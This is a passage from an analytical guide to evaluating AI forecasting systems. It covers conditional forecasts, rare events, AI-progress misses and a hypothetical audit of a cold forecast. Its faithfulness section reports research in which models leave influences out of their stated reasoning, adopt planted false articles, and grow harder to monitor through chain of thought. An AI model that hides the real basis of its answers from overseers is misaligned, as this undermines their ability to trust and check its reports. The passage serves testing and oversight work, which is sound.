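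The simulated games suggest that models have trouble judging how much to change a forecast when they learn something new. Lee and colleagues had models forecast an event in Freeciv, told them one true fact about the turns between the forecast and the event, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the change wrong, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first.

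Their starting forecasts were the bigger problem. The average squared distance between the second forecast and the true conditional probability was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's original probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. A buyer should ask "how likely is Y?" as well as "if X, how likely is Y?", because a bad answer to the second question may come from a bad answer to the first.

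Even an accurate conditional probability isn't a causal effect. Suppose, to put numbers on an example from Astral Codex Ten, that the Democrats will nominate either Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president, and that there is a 50% chance of an economic crisis first. Newsom would have a 95% chance of winning in a crisis and 45% otherwise. Ocasio-Cortez would have 90% and 40%, so she is the weaker candidate either way. But the party is drawn to her in hard times, and nominates her with 90% probability in a crisis and 10% without one. Then

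P(win | Ocasio-Cortez) = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

P(win | Newsom) = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%

Both numbers are right, but a party that took them as advice would choose the weaker candidate. Her nomination is a sign of the crisis, and the crisis is the main reason the party would win the election.

A forecaster can get the causal answer by estimating each candidate's chances with and without a crisis, then weighting the two cases equally because the overall probability of a crisis is 50%. That gives 70% for Newsom and 65% for Ocasio-Cortez. Ten such background variables produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to work through but feasible for a machine with enough computing power. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies showing how well it works. FutureSearch added an explicitly causal option after seeing a draft of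 his July article. Such a forecast will be wrong if the list omits a variable that matters, and no outcome will reveal the error, because nobody can observe the election with the other nominee.

In Freeciv, a tester can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. The institute plans to use this method to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. In a pilot for the June version, the researchers switched a civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold, but Lee and colleagues describe the results as demonstrations only. In November they ran a causal test on a simulated epidemic, with a vaccine for 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models included in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. That's encouraging but not very surprising, since the direction of a vaccine's effect is common knowledge. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic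 equation that used the figures in the report.

### Very rare events

Lee and colleagues tested forecasts of rare events using a city simulator with fires, floods and other disasters. They asked models 940 questions whose true probabilities were above zero but no more than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended partly on how the researchers asked the questions.

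An ordinary track record would barely show an error in the probability given to a rare event. Someone who gives 5% to an event with a true probability of 1.5% adds only 0.035², or about 0.0012, to their expected Brier score, but if they bought insurance at the price their forecast implies, they would pay more than three times the fair price. Outcomes also arrive too slowly to show which forecasts are accurate. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who gave each event 0.1% looks better than one who gave each 1%.

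### Fields in rapid change

Epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflations grow faster and faster until something stops them. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had language models forecast such series as ranges of values instead of yes/no probabilities. At long range, models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks forecast worse. On 50 simulated epidemics, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62. When the researchers replaced the exponential growth with steady growth and kept the crash, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models detected the exponential trend and followed it too far. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that currency reform could end the hyperinflation, then continued "But following the trend..." and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

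In the strategy game Freeciv, stronger models did better on yes/no questions but worse on long-range numerical ones. The yes/no scores didn't show the numerical errors because they don't measure how far off a forecast is. If one forecaster expects inflation of 200% and another expects a billion per cent, both will say it will "almost certainly" exceed 100% and get the same score.

In the November paper, however, Lee and colleagues replayed each game 1,000 times instead of using a single continuation, and found that stronger models did better on numerical questions at every horizon tested, up to 150 turns. They also found that the models' upper estimates were usually too low. In historical measles data, the outcome 20 weeks ahead was above the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have been 25% at most. Merrill and colleagues had used the same measles records and blamed upper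 estimates that were too high. The two papers therefore leave unclear whether the models' upper estimates tend to be too high or too low, and whether stronger models make larger errors. But in both papers the long-range estimates are badly off, and a good record on yes/no questions would not reveal this.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have failed most clearly on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath,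 a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

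One event happening after a 5% forecast proves little, because about one in twenty such events should happen if the forecaster is calibrated. Judging forecasters only on events that happened also favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%. That comparison alone doesn't show that the experts were better forecasters, because it omits the advances that didn't occur.

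Todd's numerical forecasts are better evidence, since they could have missed in either direction and most missed in the same one. But they aren't independent. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he had placed them halfway between the old trend and the new one. One such misjudgement could make dozens of forecasts wrong. Alexander says some experts don't think AI is a special case. Todd also finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the failure doesn't extend to everything connected with AI.

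### Scoring each class of question

To check its own questions, an organisation can sort them into a few classes by horizon, type and subject before looking at any scores. For each class, it then averages the difference between the system's Brier score and the experts'. Finally, it moves each class average towards the overall average, moving it further when the class has fewer questions.

The last step matters because average scores for small classes of questions are mostly noise. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the standard error for ten professionals' combined forecasts on 157 questions implies that the Brier scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.24. An average over 20 such questions would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is far larger than the gap in average score between the best human forecasters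 and the best AI forecasters.

The adjusted estimate for a class is

w × (class average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = n / (n + s²/t²)

where n is the number of questions in the class, s is the standard deviation of the score differences between questions, and t is the standard deviation of the true averages between classes. With s = 0.15, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, and t = 0.03, the ratio s²/t² is 25. Here is an invented record of 200 questions, where a positive number means that the system did worse than the experts:

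| Class | Questions | Average difference | Weight w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, under a year | 120 | −0.010 | 0.83 | −0.006 |
| Yes/no, over a year | 40 | +0.020 | 0.62 | +0.017 |
| Conditional | 25 | +0.040 | 0.50 | +0.026 |
| AI progress | 15 | +0.120 | 0.38 | +0.053 |
| All | 200 | +0.012 | | |

The system's deficit on AI progress questions shrinks by more than half but doesn't disappear. Its 95% range is roughly 0.006 to 0.099, so the system is probably worse than the experts on these questions, but how much worse is uncertain. The range for conditional questions is about −0.016 to 0.068, so there may be no deficit on those. The organisation should collect more conditional questions before deciding.

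Correlation between questions can change the estimate a lot. If the 15 AI questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they provide only about as much information as three independent questions, and the adjusted estimate falls to 0.023. The organisation's own data then provide little evidence, and Todd's much larger set of misses should count for more.

The formula also gives a dangerous result for a class with no resolved questions, such as causal questions or questions about 2040. For such a class w is zero, so the estimate is the overall average, as though the record covered that class. An organisation should enter "unknown" instead.

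### A reason or an excuse

In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had just put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He had "an 'uh oh' moment", then decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, which he acknowledged was "a bad look".

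He could be right about the range of questions the track record covers. His objection is a reason rather than an excuse if someone had excluded this class of questions before seeing the forecast, and that is only partly true here. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) had already described superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Superforecasters' poor record on AI capabilities was also public. But a treaty between rival powers is a question about diplomacy, and forecasting tournaments have asked about international politics for years.

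Alexander also argues that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, but that record is mainly about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews one well-known set of predictions for 2026 and finds that the technical ones held up while the political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't. Replacing the AI forecasters with AI experts would mean relying on people whose record doesn't cover treaties either.

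He also applied the exclusion unevenly. He didn't set aside the cold forecast's 7%, even though that forecast was about a date fourteen years away and a technology that barely exists. If commercial systems overestimate rare events as the bare models do, the treaty's true chance may be below 1%. On this evidence, his exclusion was closer to an excuse, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

An organisation can keep a dated list of the classes of question it excludes, with the evidence for excluding each class and the scores that would justify readmitting it. Someone who hasn't seen the forecast should decide which class a question belongs to. Exclusions have to apply to welcome forecasts as well as unwelcome ones. If a forecast makes somebody think of a new class to exclude, they can add it to the list for future questions, but the new exclusion doesn't apply to that forecast.

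## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the forecast

For a class of questions marked "unknown", a user has no scores to go on and will probably turn to the rationale. Reading it more closely won't show whether it is faithful. But a user can change what goes into the system and watch what comes out. Four tests work this way:

- Remove evidence that the rationale relies on, and see whether the forecast and the reasons change together.
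- Insert a misleading article, and see whether the rationale mentions it when the forecast moves.
- Force an answer before the model has written any reasoning, and compare it with the usual answer.
- Show someone the rationale, and see whether it helps them predict the system's answers to nearby questions.

The tests come from research on language models in general. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, summarise part of the history. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often rely on hidden cues in a question and leave them out of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Lanham and colleagues had looked for a different fault in 2023. They corrupted the reasoning text and checked whether the answer changed, according to Rastogi (2026), in *Does a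 model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*

A reasoning trace can leave out something that affected the answer, or the answer may not depend on the trace at all. Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a model settles on 7% immediately because similar projects usually fail, and then writes that similar projects usually fail. The trace gives the real reason for the forecast, even though writing it didn't affect the forecast.

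The most direct evidence on AI forecasters comes from Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which trained the models they tested. In July 2026 they reported removal, insertion and forced-answer tests on two related models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both are small by current standards. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs and results.

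The questions asked for a short answer and a confidence in it, rather than the probability of a yes/no outcome. One asked where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing, and the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts included five news articles.

### Removing evidence

Sarfati and colleagues deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They ran each shortened prompt three times and compared the average stated probability with the average from three runs of the full prompt. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. Across all the comparisons, the change in probability and the change in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean that a larger change in one always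 came with a larger change in the other.

They measured changes in reasoning by text similarity, averaging a score for shared words and a score for matching sequences of characters. The same prompt produces different wording each time, so they first measured how similar the three original traces were to one another. If that similarity was 0.60, and the traces written without the article had a similarity of 0.52 to the originals, the change would be 0.08. A similarity of 0.61 to the originals would count as no change.

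This measure is crude because it tracks wording. Changing "approval is likely" to "approval is unlikely" reverses a trace's argument but adds only two letters, while repeating the same argument in new words gets a high score for change. The 23% also isn't a rate of concealment, because a trace could discuss an article openly and the wording after its removal could still fall within normal variation.

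The probabilities are noisy too, because each average comes from only three runs. If single runs of the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and 35% of comparisons would exceed the five-point threshold by chance alone, the same share the study found (460 of 1,303). The true run-to-run variation may well be smaller, but some of the 460 are probably noise. Those cases would look just like cases where something influenced the forecast and the reasoning didn't mention it.

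The test can also miss real effects, because it compares stated probabilities and ignores the answers. If deleting an article switched the model's answer from one court to another at the same confidence, the test would show no effect. The 23% is a good reason to run this test on other systems, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would fail. OpenAI had the same problem with noise in its own tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method that makes estimates from this kind of intervention less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

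A removal test also needs a placebo, as Rastogi's experiments show, because any edit can change a model's answer. When a language model chooses between candidates, it often says it rejected one because the candidate's profile lacked some fact, such as a director's date of death. Rastogi inserted the missing fact and asked again, then repeated the test with a placebo, an unrelated sentence of about the same length.

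In one group of three small models, the missing fact moved the choice more often than the unrelated sentence did. Cases in which only the missing fact worked outnumbered those in which only the unrelated sentence worked by about 3.6 to 1. But this result didn't hold for three other models, or for the original three when they chose from six candidates instead of four. The clearest finding was that the unrelated sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. Without this sentence as a placebo, a tester would have attributed some of that effect to the stated reason.

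Finally, removing evidence can fail to reveal its influence. FutureSearch cited 212 sources for its cold forecast, and deleting one article about nasal sprays will not change the forecast if five others contain the same claim. The tester has to remove all the evidence for a claim at once. Even then, the model may have learned the claim in training, and instructing it to ignore what it learned works only partly, as Li and colleagues found with questions about past events. So a changed forecast is stronger evidence that the claim influenced it than an unchanged forecast is that the claim did not.

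### Inserting a misleading article

For the insertion test, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and judge whether the forecaster's traces mentioned it. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On 12 questions (2.5%), it adopted the evidence without mentioning it.

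That count is slightly generous, because a question passed if any of its three traces cited the article. If each run is counted separately, 46 of the 1,227 runs (3.8%) on questions where the article swayed the model didn't cite the article. That share is still small, but it isn't comparable to the 23% from the removal test, because the insertion test checks whether the trace mentions an article, while the removal test checks whether the wording changes.

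A model that treats a fabricated article as true on about 84% of questions isn't fit to search the open web unsupervised, even if it openly cites the article in its reasoning. The citations are still useful, because a reader who sees that a forecast rests on one unfamiliar article can check it.

Ordinary influences may be harder to detect than planted ones. The general tone of the coverage, or the order of the articles, is less conspicuous than a fabricated article that contradicts the other four, and so gives the model less that is definite to mention. Even when a trace mentions an article, it may not show how much it affected the forecast. The trace can list the article as one of several considerations when that article alone moved the forecast from 30% to 70%.

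This test can also be run without false content. Tapwal and colleagues had language models judge pairs of summaries and changed only the labels on them. In one condition they swapped the labels showing what kind of system had written each summary, and in another they added a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The labels and badges shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. A user of a forecaster could mark one article "editor's pick" and change nothing else. If the forecast moves towards that article and the rationale credits a fact that was already in it, the rationale is post hoc, at least for that part of the forecast.

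### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues ran the forced-answer test on the 32-billion-parameter model. They ran each question ten times with reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning section already inserted, so that the model had to answer immediately. On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. On two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, it matched on 64% and 56%.

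Reasoning hardly changed the model's confidence either. The rank correlation between stated confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on the other two. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

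The 67% may understate how settled the answers were. When the researchers sampled the smaller model repeatedly with reasoning, its runs gave its most common answer at most 66% of the time. The comparison is rough because that's a different model, but some of the 33% disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the reasoning.

The model had already read the articles when it gave the forced answer, so that answer could still rest on the evidence. The smaller model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't, so its answers clearly drew on the articles. The reasons it wrote afterwards may also be accurate. An experienced doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and then list the features that identify it, and the diagnosis can be sound and those features can be the ones that prompted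 it. But the forced-answer test does rule out treating the written steps as the procedure that produced the answer, so finding no mistake in them gives less assurance than it would for a mathematical proof.

Widely scattered forced answers are an easily obtained sign that the system needs more evidence. Sarfati and colleagues measured how widely the model's immediate guesses spread over different answers. In the third of questions with the widest spread, the model was right only 13% of the time even after reasoning. The articles for those questions seldom contained the correct answer, so more reasoning couldn't supply it. They also found that a simple rule that skipped the reasoning when the answer was already settled cut the generated text by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

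### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from these activations without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's final answer would be right, using questions whose answers they knew.

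A trace contains too many activations to use directly, so the probe first compresses them. The simplest method averages them over the whole text. Another takes a weighted average and learns which words to weight most. The researchers chose a third method, which records the features that tend to rise and fall together. The probe applies this method to activations from layer 21 of the model's 36, late in the reasoning, and turns the result into a probability.

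They compared this probability with the model's stated confidence using expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was badly overconfident at the top of the scale. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

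But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right one a higher probability 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for stated confidence. The probe's advantage was that its probabilities more closely matched how often answers were right. A user can often improve stated confidence in the same way by fitting a recalibration to past outcomes, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. The researchers did not recalibrate stated confidence in the main comparison, but they did in a separate test on mathematics problems. There, one model's stated confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143), although the probe was better at picking out right answers.

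The case for probes is stronger on two larger models from another developer, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probes cut calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air. They also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, although on GLM-4.7-Flash this advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed traces that revealed the answer or its probability early.

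Sarfati and colleagues also call the probes "lie detectors", because a probe's reading changed when evidence changed the forecast, even if the reasoning text stayed the same. Across 1,792 cases in which evidence was removed or inserted, the change in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the stated probability and matched its direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 removal cases where the reasoning text stayed the same, the direction matched 78.5% of the time.

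"Lie detector" is too strong a name for this. The method requires one run with the evidence and one without it, and anyone who has both can already see that the forecast moved. The probe doesn't identify which article was responsible or rule out noise, because if a run happens to come out more confident, both the activations and the stated number will probably reflect it. The comparison with the 0.215 for reasoning text is also uneven, because that figure covers only removals. The 0.565 includes insertions too, which swayed most of the forecasts and so gave the probe larger changes to track. The probes do show that the model's activations contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence distorts, and that much of this information is present before the model starts to reason. Probes reading the end of the prompt separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe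 that read the reasoning.

### Predicting the system's other answers

If a rationale reflects how a system decides, it should help an observer predict the system's answer to a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In most of the tasks, the model predicted an outcome from a short profile, such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether a patient's breast cancer would return. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the original case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a similar case, once with the model's explanation and once without it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, all from real data.

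The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Results were similar when observers saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

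This is the best evidence that stated reasons carry information about a model's behaviour, but most of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Across the five families, the substitute explanations produced 88 to 95% of the gain. So a sensible explanation of an answer helps people predict a model even if another model wrote it, and the model's own explanation helps a little more. This extra gain, which was consistent across families, is what suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons.

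Some explanations misled the observers. In 5 to 15% of cases, and about 7% for the frontier models, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

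Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, since nobody can fully predict a model whose answers to the same question vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect observer of the open model Qwen3-32B would reach a gain of 77.8%. The gain from the explanations was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

An organisation can adapt the test to its forecaster by asking a few colleagues to guess the system's answers to related questions. For the cold forecast, these might be whether colds will halve by 2050, whether they will fall by a quarter by 2040, and whether they will halve by 2040 if the project has ten times the budget. One group of colleagues sees only the original question and the 7% forecast. A second group also sees the system's rationale. A third group sees, in place of that rationale, one that a different model wrote for the same 7% from the same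 sources. The organisation then puts the related questions to the system and compares its answers with the guesses. If the first group is off by six percentage points on average and the second by four, the rationale reduced the error by a third. If the third group is also off by four, the system's rationale was informative about colds but revealed no more about the system than the other model's rationale did.

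### What may change with stronger models

The models in the Goodfire and Eternis study are far weaker than those behind the leading forecasters, and there are signs that stronger models depend less on written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

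OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also solve more problems this way. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the same link.

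A model that can solve mathematics problems without written reasoning may still use its written reasoning when it forecasts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer traces usually revealed more. That research is mainly about catching misbehaviour, but the finding may also apply to forecasters, which produce long traces when they work through dozens of sources. A system that searches in several rounds also has to write down its queries, so its search log records part of the process whatever the model does internally. Still, if a model can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything, it can probably weigh five news articles that way too, and a frontier model's forced answers may match its reasoned ones more than 67% of the time.

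The 23% and 67% figures therefore need to be replicated on frontier systems before anyone applies them to a commercial forecaster. A good replication would use yes/no probabilities and enough runs to separate real effects from noise. It would also have human readers, rather than a text-similarity score, identify which reasons changed. It should test the published forecast too, because the system merges and adjusts the individual runs to produce it.

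Most users will have to test the rationale, because they can't see the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Probes are possible only if the vendor runs them or the model's weights are public. Users can only approximate the forced-answer test, by setting the reasoning effort as low as the product allows. But they can run the removal, insertion and observer tests with just the forecast and the rationale, provided they can control which documents the system reads.

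### Auditing the cold forecast

The funder who knows of a nasal spray that people enjoy using wants to know whether doubts about adoption are actually why the forecast is as low as 7%. An evidence-removal audit can help answer that. The results below are invented, but a real audit would need the same calculations.

The funder first asks the vendor to rerun the system on a saved copy of the 212 sources, with web search turned off so that the system can't find any articles the funder deletes. If the vendor refuses, the funder can give the sources to a general-purpose model, but the audit then tests that model instead of the vendor's system. Next, the funder marks every source that bears on adoption, 12 in all. Another 12 describe how past campaigns against common diseases turned out. The rationale never mentions those campaigns, but a cautious forecaster might well start from them. A third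 set of 12, similar in length, has no bearing on the forecast and will serve as the placebo.

A pilot of ten runs on the full set of sources shows how much the forecast varies by itself. Suppose the standard deviation, s, is 3 percentage points. The funder decides that a change of 3 points would matter, since it would raise the forecast from 7% to 10%. The number of runs needed for each version of the evidence is roughly

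n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

where d is the smallest change worth detecting. The formula is the one for comparing two forecasters, doubled because the two averages now come from separate runs, each with its own noise. With s and d both equal to 3, n is 16. Detecting a change of 1.5 points would take 63 runs. With three runs per version, as in the Goodfire and Eternis study, the funder could reliably detect only a change of about 7 points, which is as large as the forecast itself.

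Running four versions 16 times each takes 64 runs, which costs $512 at $8 a forecast, and probably less with searching turned off. The funder does the runs in random order. A colleague who doesn't know which version produced each rationale then records whether it cites adoption, or the record of past campaigns, as a reason for the low number.

| Sources removed | Average forecast | Rationales citing adoption | Rationales citing past campaigns |
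|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 16 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 12 irrelevant ones | 7.2% | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 12 on adoption | 7.8% | 3 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 12 on past campaigns | 12.5% | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The placebo is the fair comparison, because removing any 12 sources leaves the system with less to read. Each difference has a margin of error of about 2.1 points either way. Without the adoption sources, the forecast is 0.6 points higher than with the placebo, with a range of −1.5 to 2.7, so a 3-point effect is unlikely. Removing those sources left the forecast almost unchanged, even though adoption disappeared from 13 of the 16 rationales.

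Removing the record of past campaigns raises the forecast by 5.3 points, with a range of 3.2 to 7.4, yet hardly any of the rationales had mentioned it. This is silent influence, and the funder can use it to decide which documents to read first. It doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because the record may be an excellent reason for giving 7%. But nobody reading the rationale would have known to check whether the past campaigns resemble this one.

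Two sets of sources are few enough to interpret like this. A funder who tested ten claims that had no effect would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, so it's better to choose beforehand the two or three claims that would change the decision.

The audit still hasn't quite answered the funder's question, because it took away bad news about adoption rather than adding good news, and the system might respond to only one of these. The direct test is to add a real report on the popular spray to the full set of sources, and compare the forecast with the one the system gives when an equally long but irrelevant report is added instead. Suppose the forecasts average 8.9% with the spray report and 7.3% with the irrelevant one, over 16 runs each. The difference is 1.6 points, with a range of −0.5 to 3.7, so there could be no effect or a fairly large one. Settling whether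 an effect of that size is real would take about 56 fresh runs of each version, or $896 in total. The funder should fix the number of runs before starting, because someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks clear is likely to mistake noise for an effect.

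## Checking the arguments in a rationale that may be post hoc

Suppose a real audit found, like the invented one, that doubts about adoption had almost no effect on the 7% cold forecast. People may still refuse to use a nasal spray every day for a mild illness, and that would be a good reason for a low forecast however the system got its number. So a reader who no longer trusts the rationale as a record of how the system reached 7% can still check its claims about colds, as they would check anyone else's.

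### One claim at a time

Few readers will check all 212 sources behind an $8 forecast, so they need to choose which claims to check first. A simple way is to estimate how far the forecast should move if each claim were false, and start with the claims that would move it most. For each of these, the reader finds the passage in the source and checks whether it supports the claim as worded and covers the same years and people as the question. The reader also counts articles based on the same press release as one source.

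A reader can find some problems without opening a source. Astral Codex Ten prints the whole rationale for the cold forecast, including the claim that experts in late 2025 didn't expect a cold vaccine within five years. That may well be true, but it only covers the period to late 2030, and the question runs to 2040. The rationale also cites the trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light produced no significant drop in infections. This could mean the light doesn't work or the trial was too small to tell. If the confidence interval ran from, say, a 35% drop to a 15% rise, the light could still be very useful.

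The timeline argument may contain a mistake. The project's roadmap puts commercial products at least five to seven years away, perhaps in 2031 to 2033, which leaves seven to nine years for people to start using them. But the rationale lists late-stage trials and regulatory approval among the steps that must still fit into that time. Companies normally finish both before they sell a medical product. Unless the roadmap uses "commercialization" in an unusual sense, the rationale counts the same delay twice.

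These problems all make the forecast look better supported than it is, but they don't show that 7% is too low. The strongest claim, that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of vaccine work have failed, is still sound and might justify 7% by itself.

The reader should also ask the system, in a new session, what would change the forecast. A useful answer includes an event people could observe in the next few years, such as a trial in which a spray prevented half of all colds, and the forecast that would follow. If the system answers that such a trial would raise the forecast only to 8%, the lack of an effective product can't be what is keeping the forecast low, even if the rationale implies that it is.

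### Multiplying the conditions

Since the rationale gives no probabilities for its chain of requirements, the reader can ask for them and multiply the answers. Leaving measurement aside for the moment, the requirements are roughly these:

- A: somebody develops a product that prevents most colds.
- B: regulators approve it and it goes on sale early enough to matter by 2040.
- C: enough people use it to halve the rate of colds.

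The probability that all three happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each question should go to a separate session whose context excludes the 7%, the rationale and the other answers. Otherwise the test is useless, because a model given the 7% can easily produce three numbers that multiply to it. If the sessions have web search, the reader should also block the Astral Codex Ten page that includes the 7%.

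Suppose the answers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 7.5%, which fits the forecast. If the answers are instead 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the product is 21%, three times the forecast.

When asking about B and C, the reader has to specify that the earlier steps succeeded. If the reader only asks how likely it is that enough people will use an effective product, the answer consistent with the first set of numbers is 7.5%, because that outcome already requires A and B. Likewise, the answer for B should be 15%. Multiplying the three answers gives 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.075, or about 0.3%, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the system's answers were inconsistent.

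Answers also vary between sessions. If their standard deviation is 8 percentage points, one answer to each of three questions, centred on 30%, 50% and 50%, gives a product anywhere from about 2% to 13%, which would fit almost any low forecast. Averaging eight sessions per question narrows the range to about 6% to 9%. That takes 24 sessions, or $192 if each costs as much as the original forecast.

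If meeting all three conditions would halve colds, a product of 21% shows that the system's answers contradict one another, but not which answer is wrong. The 7% could be too low, or the sessions could have produced too high an estimate for one of the steps, which is quite possible given how badly models have done on conditional questions. But the system's own estimates for the three conditions can't justify 7%, so either some other factor lowers the forecast or the forecast is a mistake.

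Measurement is an obvious candidate. If the question counts a halving only when official statistics show one, the chain has a fourth requirement, and a one-in-three chance of adequate statistics would reduce 21% to exactly 7%. If the question is about colds themselves, statistics aren't part of the chain and the contradiction remains. The reader has to work out what the question means before interpreting the test result.

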